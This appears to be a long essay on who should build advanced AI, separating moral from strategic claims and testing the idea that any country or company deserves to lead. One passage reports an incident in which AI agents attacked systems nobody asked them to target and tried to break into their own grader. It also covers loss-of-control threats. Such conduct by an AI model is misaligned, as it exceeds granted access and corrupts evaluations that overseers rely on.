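# Who Should Develop Advanced AI: Moral Desert and Strategic Incentives

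## Two questions in the debate over who should build advanced AI

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap between superintelligence and people could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. They also report that many observers expect AI on a par with the most competent humans within a decade, and that a few think it is already here. A few frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time, are competing to build advanced AI. The debate over who should build it is about which country or company ought to lead this competition and what each competitor stands to gain or lose by racing.

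A normative question is about what ought to happen or who ought to have something, such as whether the United States ought to lead China in AI. A strategic question is about what actors will do, given what they want and what they expect others to do, such as whether China would speed up if the United States did. People who argue about AI often move between the two, sometimes within a sentence, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

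### The Mytilene debate

The oldest clear case of the distinction comes from Athens in 427 BC, during the war with Sparta. Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos, had revolted against Athenian rule. It had more independence than other subject cities, and a Peloponnesian fleet had crossed the Aegean to help it, so the Athenians suspected a long-planned betrayal. When the city fell, the assembly voted in anger to kill all its grown men and enslave the women and children, and sent a galley with the order to Paches, the commander there. By the next day many citizens regretted the decree, and the authorities put it to a second vote. *The Mitylenian Debate*, an extract from book 3 of Thucydides' history of the war, gives the speeches of two men who disagreed.

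Cleon, who had won the first vote, argued mainly that Mytilene was guilty. It had suffered no oppression, he told the assembly; it had chosen to attack Athens when its chances looked good, and the common people had joined the aristocrats and should die with them. He also argued that harsh punishment served Athens' interest, because if allies who rebelled freely suffered no more than those forced into it by an enemy, all of them would rebel on the slightest excuse. He called his advice both just and expedient, but added that even if it was unjust, a city that meant to keep an empire had to punish rebels as its interest required.

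Diodotus replied that the question was "not their guilt, but our interests". He would recommend neither death for the guilty nor mercy for people with a claim to it unless it served Athens. He argued that the death penalty would not deter other cities, because rebels always expect to win. If the people of a rebel city will be killed whether they surrender early or late, they have no reason to surrender early, so Athens would pay for a long siege and capture a ruin that yields no revenue. The common people in the subject cities were also mostly on Athens' side, and at Mytilene they had handed over the town as soon as they got weapons. If Athens killed them anyway, the next aristocrats to revolt would have the people with them from the start. He therefore proposed that Athens try the men whom Paches had sent back as guilty and leave the rest alone.

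Diodotus narrowly won the vote, which was by show of hands. A second galley, whose crew ate at the oars, brought the reprieve to Lesbos just after Paches had read the first order. The Athenians still executed the supposed ringleaders, more than a thousand men, on Cleon's motion, and later divided most of the island's land among their own citizens.

So Cleon appealed to justice to defend a massacre, while Diodotus appealed to Athens' interest to argue for mercy. Diodotus still relied on moral claims. He told the Athenians that their assembly was not a court of justice and that its business was to make Mytilene useful to the city, which is a claim about what the assembly ought to do. He also let slip that killing the people of Mytilene would be a crime against benefactors. And he got a hearing because citizens had come to think it cruel to condemn a whole city for what some of its people had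 done. He kept the question of guilt separate from the question of policy by granting Cleon the verdict of guilt, for the sake of argument, and showing that the massacre did not follow from it.

### Sorting what people say about AI

In September 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies asked for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case first in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, backed him. President Trump did not, and wrote on Truth Social, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026).

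Read literally, that slogan is about payoffs, meaning the value an actor itself places on an outcome. Trump claims that the payoff from coming first far outweighs everything else. Xi Jinping could make the same claim in the same words, and it would be just as true or false, so it gives no reason why the United States ought to win.

The rest of the post separates the two questions less cleanly. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which is a view about who should control AI. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the day before the post, he told reporters in Ireland that people calling for guardrails were raising "things that won't happen". This is a forecast rather than a moral claim. It matters to the strategic question because the payoff from racing depends on how likely a disaster is.

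"The free world must prevail" is a normative claim. It comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, and expresses the judgment that democracies, rather than dictatorships, ought to lead. "Must" can mean a duty or a condition of survival, and Aschenbrenner means both, since he pairs the judgment with forecasts about the military power that superintelligence would bring.

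Amodei combines the two kinds of claim even more closely. He writes that declining to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He is making a strategic claim that others will go ahead if careful developers hold back. He is also judging, without arguing for it at that point, that those others ought not to have AI. His warning in the same essay about a commercial "race to the bottom" is entirely strategic, and a reader could accept it without any view on who deserves to win.

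*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a mostly normative reply to Amodei. Karpf agrees with him that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and argues that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. This objection would still apply if all of Amodei's forecasts came true, because it concerns his authority rather than his accuracy. Scribner also reported a statement by Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, that fear-mongering, confrontation and competition would disrupt global AI governance. This statement is harder to classify, because it is worded as a prediction but plainly serves as a reproach.

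### What a recommendation to race assumes

A recommendation cannot stay on one side of the line. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the government to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AI that performs at the level of the most competent humans. Written out, the case for such a program needs something like the following steps:

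1. Whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
2. If the United States holds back, China will probably get there first.
3. By racing, the United States can get there first and still control what it has built.
4. The United States ought to have the decisive advantage rather than China.
5. Therefore the United States ought to race.

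Only the claim about who ought to have the advantage is a moral judgment. Without it, the remaining premises describe a contest and give Beijing the same reason to race as they give Washington.

An American official might answer that no verdict on China is necessary, because a government's job is to look after its own country. This is a respectable answer, and Diodotus said much the same about the assembly. But it is still a normative premise, and a Chinese official can use it just as well. It can be used to justify advice to one side, but not to show that anyone else should want that side to win.

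The forecasts are just as necessary. Someone can be certain that democracies ought to lead and still think that racing is a bad way to achieve that. Rendall and colleagues advise the United States against provoking a race, for reasons that have little to do with the merits of either government. At most one side can win, and it might be China. A race could also start a war, for instance by pushing states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons or by making each fear that the balance of power is shifting against it. And developers in a hurry may neglect safety and build AI that nobody can control. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, this weakens the claim that China will get there first if the United States holds back.

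Analysts disagree about whether a lead in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years, or possibly months, would be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They also cite other analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that talk of "leading in AI" leaves out most of the argument, including which capabilities matter, how large the lead must be, how long it must last, and how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also count.

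Bauschard's sharpest question is why, if AI becomes powerful enough to override all those other factors, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. A more powerful superintelligence would make winning more valuable, but it would also make it harder to assume that the winner would stay in control.

Loss of control is an outcome in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Official definitions are somewhat wider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes any case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might also give up control passively, without any system trying to take it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that experts disagree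 widely about how likely these outcomes are.

Amodei offers some evidence from real systems. In an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, and the episode fell far short of the outcome in the definition. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. This is his own extrapolation, but the incident makes it hard to assume without argument that AI systems will stay under control.

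### The competition in late 2026

The leading AI companies are American. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the American frontier models, and Google is the other major American developer. Karpf judged in September that Anthropic was winning. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California's legal test for a frontier developer now covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, and that the law singles out developers with revenues above $500 million a year. Because the computing threshold is fixed, it will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, even if they are behind the leaders.

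Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as the upper end of what may happen, so the figure is better read as a forecast than as a measurement. According to Parekh, Chinese companies had stayed close by using smuggled chips from the American firm Nvidia, renting Nvidia chips in data centers just outside China, and training their own models on the outputs of the best American ones, a technique called distillation. In November 2026 the US government and the American companies moved to block all three methods.

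The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and combined that with Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site probably has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, and even the top of the range is only about an eighth.

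One pair of building sites is limited evidence for comparing two countries, but chip production shows a similar pattern. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. China has plenty of energy but not enough good chips, and both Epoch AI studies attribute much of that shortage to American export controls.

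People draw opposite policy conclusions from this lead. Trump cites it as something to protect by pressing on, while Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown could buy time for safety work without giving it up. The size of the lead, whether nine months or two years, can't settle which of them is right, because they also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. It also doesn't show whether the country that holds the lead ought to hold it.

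## What it would mean to deserve to build advanced AI

People who think a country or company ought to lead in AI often say that it deserves to. Moral desert means being worthy of something because of what one has done or is. But people also say "deserve" when they mean that someone has a right to something under the rules, would do a job well, or has the authority to decide. A developer might fit one of these descriptions and none of the others.

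### Desert and its basis

Much later work on desert starts from Feinberg's analysis in *Justice and Personal Desert* (1970). On his account, a person deserves something because of a characteristic they have or something they have done, which philosophers call the basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* writes this as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is whoever is deserving, M is what they deserve and B is the basis.

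Feinberg held that nobody can give a definitive list of the bases of desert, because what counts as a basis depends on the treatment deserved. A good paper can make a student deserve a high grade, and an industrial accident can make a worker deserve compensation from a negligent employer, but the accident is not a basis for a high grade. The claim "OpenAI deserves to lead" is therefore incomplete without a basis and a reason to think that basis supports leading, rather than a bonus or praise.

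Grant Babcock, who quotes the essay at length on Libertarianism.org, gives Feinberg's example of the American presidency. To be eligible, a candidate must be at least thirty-five and a natural-born citizen. To deserve the office, the candidate needs intelligence, honesty, fair-mindedness, a program that is good for the country and the skill to make it work. To be entitled to it, the candidate must win a majority of electoral votes. Feinberg thought that desert is always some reason to give a person something, but that entitlement usually prevails when the two conflict.

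A runner deserves a medal for having run well, regardless of what she will do with it. Every item on Feinberg's presidential list, by contrast, matters because of what the president will do in office. The political theorist Michael Walzer went further, denying that anyone can deserve an office. Mulligan's *On the Distribution of Jobs* quotes his reason, which is that an office belongs to the people it serves, and they or their agents may fill it as they please, within limits. Walzer added that a search committee, unlike a jury, looks forward as well as back, predicting how each candidate will perform.

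Leading in advanced AI is more like holding an office than winning a medal, because whoever leads will make decisions that affect everyone. But nobody created this office, and no committee exists to fill it.

### Entitlement, fitness and legitimacy

Suppose a few researchers discover a training method that improves every later model, and a larger company makes all the money from it. The researchers deserve credit, in the strict sense of desert, and perhaps a share of the proceeds, even if no contract or other rule entitles them to either.

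To be entitled to something is to have a claim to it under a rule, whether or not one is worthy of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a wealthy man who leaves his fortune to a rich, vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor, kind one. The vicious grandchild is entitled to the money, though the kind one deserves at least some of it. Similarly, a company that bought its chips lawfully, paid its engineers and trained a model is entitled to sell access to it, even if its founders owe their position only to having rich friends at the right time. A Chinese laboratory with excellent engineers may deserve better chips than it has, but under American export controls it is not entitled to buy them.

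In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick bases justice on entitlement. People hold their property justly if they acquired it justly or received it through a just transfer, whether or not they are talented, needy or hard-working. A further principle covers putting past injustices right. Applied to AI, the theory would make a company's claim to its model depend on how it got its data, chips and money. If the company unlawfully copied books or a rival's model, the principle of putting injustices right would apply. Libertarians like Nozick also hold that each person fully owns himself, so even a flawless title to a model would not give a company authority over people who have transferred nothing to it.

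Fitness means being likely to do a job well, whether or not one has earned the job. If a regulator forces a company to let its safety staff stop product launches, the company deserves little praise for the arrangement, but it is fitter to handle a dangerous model than a rival whose sales department decides when to launch.

If a developer's leadership would have good consequences, that is evidence that the developer is fit to lead, but it doesn't show that the developer deserves to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel case: punishing an innocent person might have good consequences, but the person wouldn't deserve it. Philosophers disagree about why such facts don't make someone deserving. One proposal is that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving, but restaurant customers who fall ill from spoiled food seem to deserve compensation even though they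 aren't responsible for their illness.

Legitimacy is a different concept again. It is the right to decide for others, gained through their consent or a fair procedure. A regulator answerable to an elected parliament may have the right to halt a training run even if its officials understand the model less well than the engineers do.

### What a developer might deserve it for

Scientific contribution is the most natural basis for deserving to build advanced AI, but it raises the problem of how to divide the credit. The philosopher Michael Boylan imagined two puzzle makers, one who finishes a puzzle that is already 80 percent complete and another who starts from nothing and completes 80 percent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his observation that people commonly credit the one who finished, though he did far less. Whichever company first builds advanced AI will be in much the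 same position, because it will have added the last pieces to decades of work by other people, some of them at rival companies. A claim of desert must also rest on a fact about the claimant, and it isn't obvious that a company keeps its claim when the scientists behind the discovery have left.

Even if credit for discoveries were easy to divide, it would not establish who deserves to control advanced AI. People who make discoveries deserve prizes, citations, gratitude and perhaps royalties. Their skill at making discoveries bears on whether they can build advanced AI, but not on whether they should control it.

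Effort and investment don't establish desert either. Effort usually supports a claim of desert only when the goal is worthwhile, and people disagree about whether racing to advanced AI is worthwhile. Feinberg also doubted that income can be a prize or a reward. According to Babcock, he thought people deserve extra income only as compensation for burdens, as garbage collectors do for unpleasant work. He accepted that high pay can encourage useful activity but considered this separate from desert. By that reasoning, an investor who put billions into data centers may be entitled to the returns, and a government may be wise to let such investors profit to encourage more investment. Neither point shows that the investor deserves to run what was built with the money.

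A good moral record seems a better basis for deserving to build advanced AI. Kant and Leibniz thought that morally excellent people deserve happiness, and a company that keeps its promises when breaking them would be profitable surely deserves some trust. Yet much of anyone's moral record is irrelevant to a given job. Mulligan, who believes strongly in hiring by desert, argues that an employer should consider an applicant's criminal past only if it shows how well the person would do the work. By the same standard, a developer's gifts to charity matter very little compared with a habit of misleading its own auditors.

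A safety record is the basis for desert that best suits the task, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A laboratory that has never caused an accident may have been careful or lucky, or may never have had a model capable of serious harm. The Hugging Face incident that Amodei described did little damage, but that is reassuring only if somebody's precautions limited it. Anyone who asks whether good results came from precautions that will also work on stronger models is using the record to predict future safety, and so is judging the laboratory's fitness rather than what it deserves.

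### The objection from luck

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves their natural talents or their starting place in society, and that even the character that lets a person make an effort depends largely on fortunate circumstances. On a common reading, this implies that people deserve little or nothing, because undeserved advantages contribute to everything they do.

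The objection seems to apply very well to AI developers. An American laboratory benefits from nearby investors and universities, a supply of Nvidia chips, and a government that restricts its foreign competitors, and its founders deserve hardly any of these advantages. A laboratory in China with equally able staff did not start with the same advantages.

Schmidtz (2008), in *How to Deserve*, calls this kind of reasoning the "big bang" theory of desert, because it would require people to deserve everything in the history of the universe that put them in a position to act. He replies that luck plays some part in every outcome, but people are merely lucky only when they have supplied no effort or excellence of their own. The more they supply, the less weight we give to the luck. Schmidtz also points out that nobody holds objects to this standard. People say the Grand Canyon deserves its reputation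 without asking whether it deserved to have a river run through it. He admits that this doesn't refute a determined skeptic, who can still choose to say that nobody deserves anything.

Nozick replied that people can be entitled to what they make with their talents even if they don't deserve those talents. This defends the company's ownership of its model on grounds of entitlement rather than desert.

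In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, T. M. Scanlon reads Rawls more narrowly, as saying that nobody deserves a special reward just because their abilities are scarce. This version survives Schmidtz's reply because it doesn't require anyone to deserve their own talents, and it is more damaging to frontier developers. Only a handful of organizations can train the most capable models. That scarcity lets them charge high prices and win concessions from governments, but it isn't an achievement beyond the work they have done.

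### Earning the lead afterwards

Schmidtz argues that people can come to deserve an opportunity through what they do after receiving it. Many philosophers hold instead that desert depends only on what someone has already done, so a person who has not earned an opportunity by the time it arrives can never deserve it. But when a new employee gets a surprisingly good job and vows to work hard to deserve it, nobody tells her that it is too late. Schmidtz also imagines two students who receive scholarships through a clerical error. One works hard and earns excellent grades, while the other parties through the year until the university expels her for cheating. Neither had earned the scholarship beforehand, but Schmidtz thinks the first student came to deserve hers through her work.

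On Schmidtz's account, someone who gets an opportunity by luck can come to deserve it later by using it well. Someone can also deserve a chance now, in the sense of being worth choosing, if she is the kind of person who will use it well. Peter Celello objects that a person who deserves something at a given time must have some relevant feature at that time, and that a future performance can't be one. This seems right about rewards, but it is weaker against Schmidtz's view of opportunities. In the first case, the person becomes deserving only after she has performed. In the second, she already has the relevant disposition, just as salt is soluble before anybody puts it in water.

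Suppose the major governments agreed to let one company go ahead while its rivals held back. On Schmidtz's view, the company could come to deserve its lead by doing justice to the opportunity, even if it had got ahead partly by luck. That might mean keeping its systems under control, spreading the benefits widely and giving up its special position on schedule. Nobody could say whether it deserved the lead until it had done these things or failed to.

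How the company got ahead would still matter if it involved theft. Schmidtz adds in a footnote that if somebody gives you the chance to use stolen property, using it well is not enough to make you deserve that chance. Likewise, if a developer took the lead by stealing a rival's model, being careful afterwards would not be enough to make it deserve the chance to build advanced AI.

The account works less well for disasters. Schmidtz says that if a candidate fails through bad luck, we can't hold it against her. By this standard, a company that took every reasonable precaution and still lost control of its system would have deserved to be chosen. That may judge the company's character correctly, but a government deciding whom to trust cares at least as much about the chance of failure.

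A bad verdict may also come too late for anyone to act on it. A university can expel a student who wastes a scholarship, and an employer can dismiss a lazy recruit. But if the lead gave a company a decisive advantage, nobody might be able to take it away by the time everyone learned that the company had not deserved their trust. Schmidtz's view therefore supports a revocable lead better than a permanent one. It also assumes that somebody entrusted the developer with the lead. In the actual competition nobody has given any developer the lead on trust, and a company that simply took it can't claim that the world placed a bet on its character.

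### Three invented cases

A laboratory might make most of the important discoveries in the field, yet release each new model as soon as it runs, test it only afterwards and ignore its own engineers' warnings. It would deserve prizes for its discoveries, and may well be entitled to its models and patents. But it would plainly be unfit to control anything more dangerous, and if it put other people at risk without good reason, it would deserve blame as well as credit. Thanking it some other way would be the natural answer to admirers who might call it ungrateful to pass the laboratory over.

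Suppose a laboratory has discovered nothing, but licenses other people's methods, follows them competently and stops whenever its tests look wrong. The reckless scientists could fairly complain if this laboratory accepted a prize for their work. It is much less clear that they could complain if a government chose it to run the most capable system, because running such a system safely is a different task from inventing it. Carefulness alone wouldn't be enough, though. A laboratory so confused that it always stops is harmless but useless, and one that has only handled weak models has not shown that it would stay cautious under competitive pressure.

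The last case is a state that has kept its treaties, attacked nobody and regulated its AI companies strictly. It will hold an election in three months, and the party likely to win has promised to scrap the regulations and use AI to intimidate the neighbors. If the lead is a reward for past conduct, the state has as good a claim as any. But the reward would probably go to people who opposed the conduct that earned it, much as the fortune went to the vicious grandchild.

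One could argue that the state itself is the deserving party and stays the same when its government changes. This view is coherent, since groups can deserve things, and it works well enough for an honor or the repayment of a debt, but not for a power that the next government will use. The state's fitness to hold that power depends on who will be in charge, so an election may end it even if the winning party has a sound democratic right to govern at home. Anyone who feels that the state's claim to the lead has weakened before the vote, although its record has not changed, is probably judging its fitness.

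### Whether anyone can deserve power

Mulligan would give desert a larger role. He thinks the best-qualified applicant deserves the job, and that employers who pick someone else for reasons unrelated to merit do her an injustice. In reply to Walzer, he argues that most offices don't literally belong to the people they serve. A college owes its students competent teachers, for example, but its teaching posts don't belong to them. He also sees no conflict between considering past achievements and future benefits, since someone can deserve a post for what she has achieved and also benefit others by holding it. By the same principle, he thinks voters should choose leaders purely on merit.

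But Mulligan makes an exception for political power. Suppose one candidate is plainly better than another, but a foreign despot hates her so much that her election would probably start a war. Mulligan says that justice still requires electing her, but that avoiding the war matters more. Political offices affect so many people, he argues, that departing from merit can sometimes prevent great harm. Control of superintelligence would affect at least as many people. So even on a view that takes desert seriously, showing that a country deserves the lead would not settle whether it should have it, particularly if a rival might go to war to stop it.

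Other philosophers doubt that qualifications create a claim to a job. Carey, in *Justice in Hiring*, argues that justice often calls for a lottery among applicants who are good enough, because each has an equal claim to meaningful work. *The Duty to Hire on Merit* separates arguments that the best candidate has a claim to the job from arguments that the employer owes a duty to the other people affected, such as clients, colleagues and society.

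That distinction helps test claims about AI. Suppose a government picks a worse laboratory over a better one to build advanced AI, and the result is a catastrophe. The better laboratory has a grievance, but a small one compared with everyone else's. The balance can be different for an ordinary job, because work matters a great deal to the person who does it and a slightly worse accountant does little harm. When the job is mostly power over other people, nearly all the reasons for choosing carefully come from the interests of those people.

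It is also hard to see how a company's past achievements could entitle it to control over strangers. People who had nothing to do with its research would have to provide that reward by submitting to its decisions. They may owe the company thanks, or money if they use its products. The most plausible thing a developer can deserve is a chance to do a dangerous job. It deserves that chance, in Schmidtz's sense, if it is worth choosing, which depends almost entirely on how well it would do the job.

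Much of the public argument fits this reading. Aschenbrenner's case for the free world and Amodei's fear of authoritarian powers both rest largely on how the winner would use AI, and Karpf's objection to Amodei is about legitimacy. Some arguments are about desert in the strict sense, such as the complaint that Chinese companies have copied American models and are profiting from work they didn't do. This may be a good argument for compensation or for blocking the copying, but it is weak evidence of which country would handle superintelligence more safely.

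Treating desert as fitness also leaves less room for self-flattery. David Hume warned that people tend to overrate their own merit, so a rule of giving goods to the most deserving would settle nothing and tear society apart. Rival AI laboratories, each convinced of its own good character, are an example. Judgments of fitness suffer from the same vanity, but outsiders can check them against tests, incident reports and the rules a company actually follows. Mulligan sensibly advises against judging an individual by the average of a group when better information is available. An inspector who can examine a laboratory's safety procedures shouldn't rely on its country's reputation.

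Fitness depends on meeting a standard as well as on beating the competition. In *Do People Deserve Their Economic Rents?*, Mulligan (2018) notes that the best-qualified applicant may still not be good enough for the job. An employer can then leave the post empty. If no frontier developer can yet control what it is trying to build, even the most careful of them is not fit to build it.

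## The argument that democracies should lead

The best-known argument for an American lead is that democracies would use advanced AI better than dictatorships would, and so ought to build it first. Both parties in Washington mostly take the conclusion for granted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden's farewell address, in which he insisted that America rather than China must lead the world in AI, and a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China.

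Company leaders supply more of the reasoning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, notes that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing such AI before authoritarian ones do. Anthropic made this company policy in a 2026 paper. "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment," Anthropic wrote. The full argument runs like this:

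1. Whoever leads in advanced AI gains large and lasting power.
2. The leader's values shape what it does with that power.
3. Democracies would use the power better than authoritarian states would.
4. The leading state will stay democratic and keep control of its AI.
5. Racing raises the chance that a democracy leads by more than it raises the risk of disaster.
6. Therefore democracies ought to race.

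Calling democracies "better" than authoritarian states is a moral judgment. The claims that a leader's values shape its conduct and that the leader will stay democratic are also about character, but they are predictions. How much power a lead brings and how racing changes the odds are strategic questions, and whether anyone can control the AI is mostly an engineering question.

### What the leader would gain

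In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology twenty to thirty years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could create a similar technological gap. He thinks the leading country could even disarm a nuclear power, perhaps by using better sensors to find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage its missiles.

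The Gulf War shows what a large gap in military technology can do, but not that a lead in AI would produce one. Bauschard asks, "Lead in what?" The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and fall behind a Chinese one in October. Bauschard thinks only specific gaps matter, such as a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect, counter or recover from.

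*Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) distinguishes five contests: building the best models, using AI in the economy, supplying it to other countries, adopting it in government and the armed forces, and a race to the bottom that both sides should avoid. Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, judged in November 2025 that the United States had a meaningful lead in building models, but that China was much closer or ahead in nearly all the others.

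Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, had already partly answered Bauschard. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Each generation of such AI could help design the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead. If so, a lead in AI research matters most, because it could soon produce leads in weapons, hacking and much else. Amodei also expects that only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against AI-run drones, cyberattacks and propaganda.

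This reply depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) doubts that either country will get far enough ahead. He writes that Chinese laboratories trail by only months, that even many optimistic researchers have grown skeptical of a runaway, and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. Rendall and colleagues, writing later in 2026, think the early stages of a runaway may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents do. Even if they are right, building drones still requires minerals, factories and supply chains, so Bauschard's point applies until AI can run those too.

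Amodei's fallback argument doesn't depend on one power gaining a decisive advantage. He writes that even if several powers had advanced AI and none could defeat the others, each could use it to repress its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This is a good reason to fear authoritarian AI but a weaker reason to race, because a rival could still build the tools of repression a year or two later unless the leader used its lead to stop it.

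Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it had clearly lost the AI race. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. That might keep the peace, but it would leave the Chinese Communist Party free to perfect its surveillance state at home. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls Amodei's position strange because he wants to help arm the American government against China, yet concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI.

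### Whether the leader's values spread with its technology

Many people who fear a Chinese lead in AI expect it to spread Chinese values. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, describes three ways this might happen. Under "breakaway dominance", one country gets so far ahead that its power grows in every field and its values spread too, much as British law, language and institutions spread with the Industrial Revolution. "Encoded values" are the ethics that developers build into AI systems, on purpose or without noticing. "Emergent control regimes" are the rules and institutions that rival powers work out over time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

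According to Drexel, American leaders mostly assume that the United States will achieve breakaway dominance in AI, so they avoid asking what American AI is supposed to be for. His best evidence against them is the internet, which shows that inventing a technology doesn't guarantee it will carry the inventors' values. American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard for anyone to control, but the Chinese Communist Party used it for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies.

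Encoding values takes more deliberate work, and Drexel thinks China is doing more of it. Chinese regulations require frontier systems to "uphold core socialist values". Kahl worries that if such models dominate abroad, they will affect what people there learn and how readily they accept surveillance and censorship. Drexel thinks American developers pay more attention to ethics and safety, but some of their products may already weaken democracy by spreading deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and extreme content.

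Drexel's emphasis has changed. *Promethean Rivalry*, his 2025 report for CNAS, examined what AI might do to the conduct of war, the power of the state, genetic engineering and the risk of catastrophe. He expected little cooperation from China on any of these and feared that two nearly equal rivals would push each other to lower their standards. He concluded that the United States had to pursue decisive technical superiority, along with a more attractive vision of democratic AI. By June 2026 he thought that the fixation on superiority was distracting Washington from diplomacy and from that democratic vision. He warned that cheap Chinese models might spread around the world while slightly better American ones did little to promote American values.

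How much a leader's values matter depends on the size of its lead. If the lead is large enough to dominate everyone else, the people who control the AI can impose whatever they like. If the lead is only a matter of months, values spread through products, prices and treaties, and a country can do well at those without having the best model. For example, the United States had already lost its nuclear monopoly in 1953, when President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Drexel credits the offer with laying the foundation for the International Atomic Energy Agency and pushing the Soviet Union into an expensive contest to build reactors for other countries.

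### How bad a future led by the Communist Party would be

The strongest case against an authoritarian lead is that AI could let dictators rule without human enforcers. Dictators today are limited by their need for soldiers, police and informers, some of whom will refuse to fire on a crowd or will change sides. Amodei argues that with AI, armed drones could follow every citizen, and a system that read all electronic communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so openly. Aschenbrenner adds that no past dictatorship has been permanent, but one with a perfectly obedient robot army might be.

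Neither man's argument depends on hostility to China itself. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat because China, more than any other country, combines skill in AI with an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance, which it already uses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions. One of his reasons for preferring democracy doesn't depend on American values being correct. He writes, "I don't know what the right values are," so he trusts institutions that let people experiment, compete and correct mistakes.

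This shows that a future led by the Party could be terrible, but not how bad it would probably be. Someone who cares only about welfare might expect it to be fairly comfortable. Rulers whom nobody can overthrow have less to fear from protests and ridicule, so they might police daily life less than the Party does now. AI might also plan an economy well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, the 1958–1962 campaign that led to mass famine. And if AI makes a country enormously rich, even a selfish government could give everyone a good living at little cost to itself.

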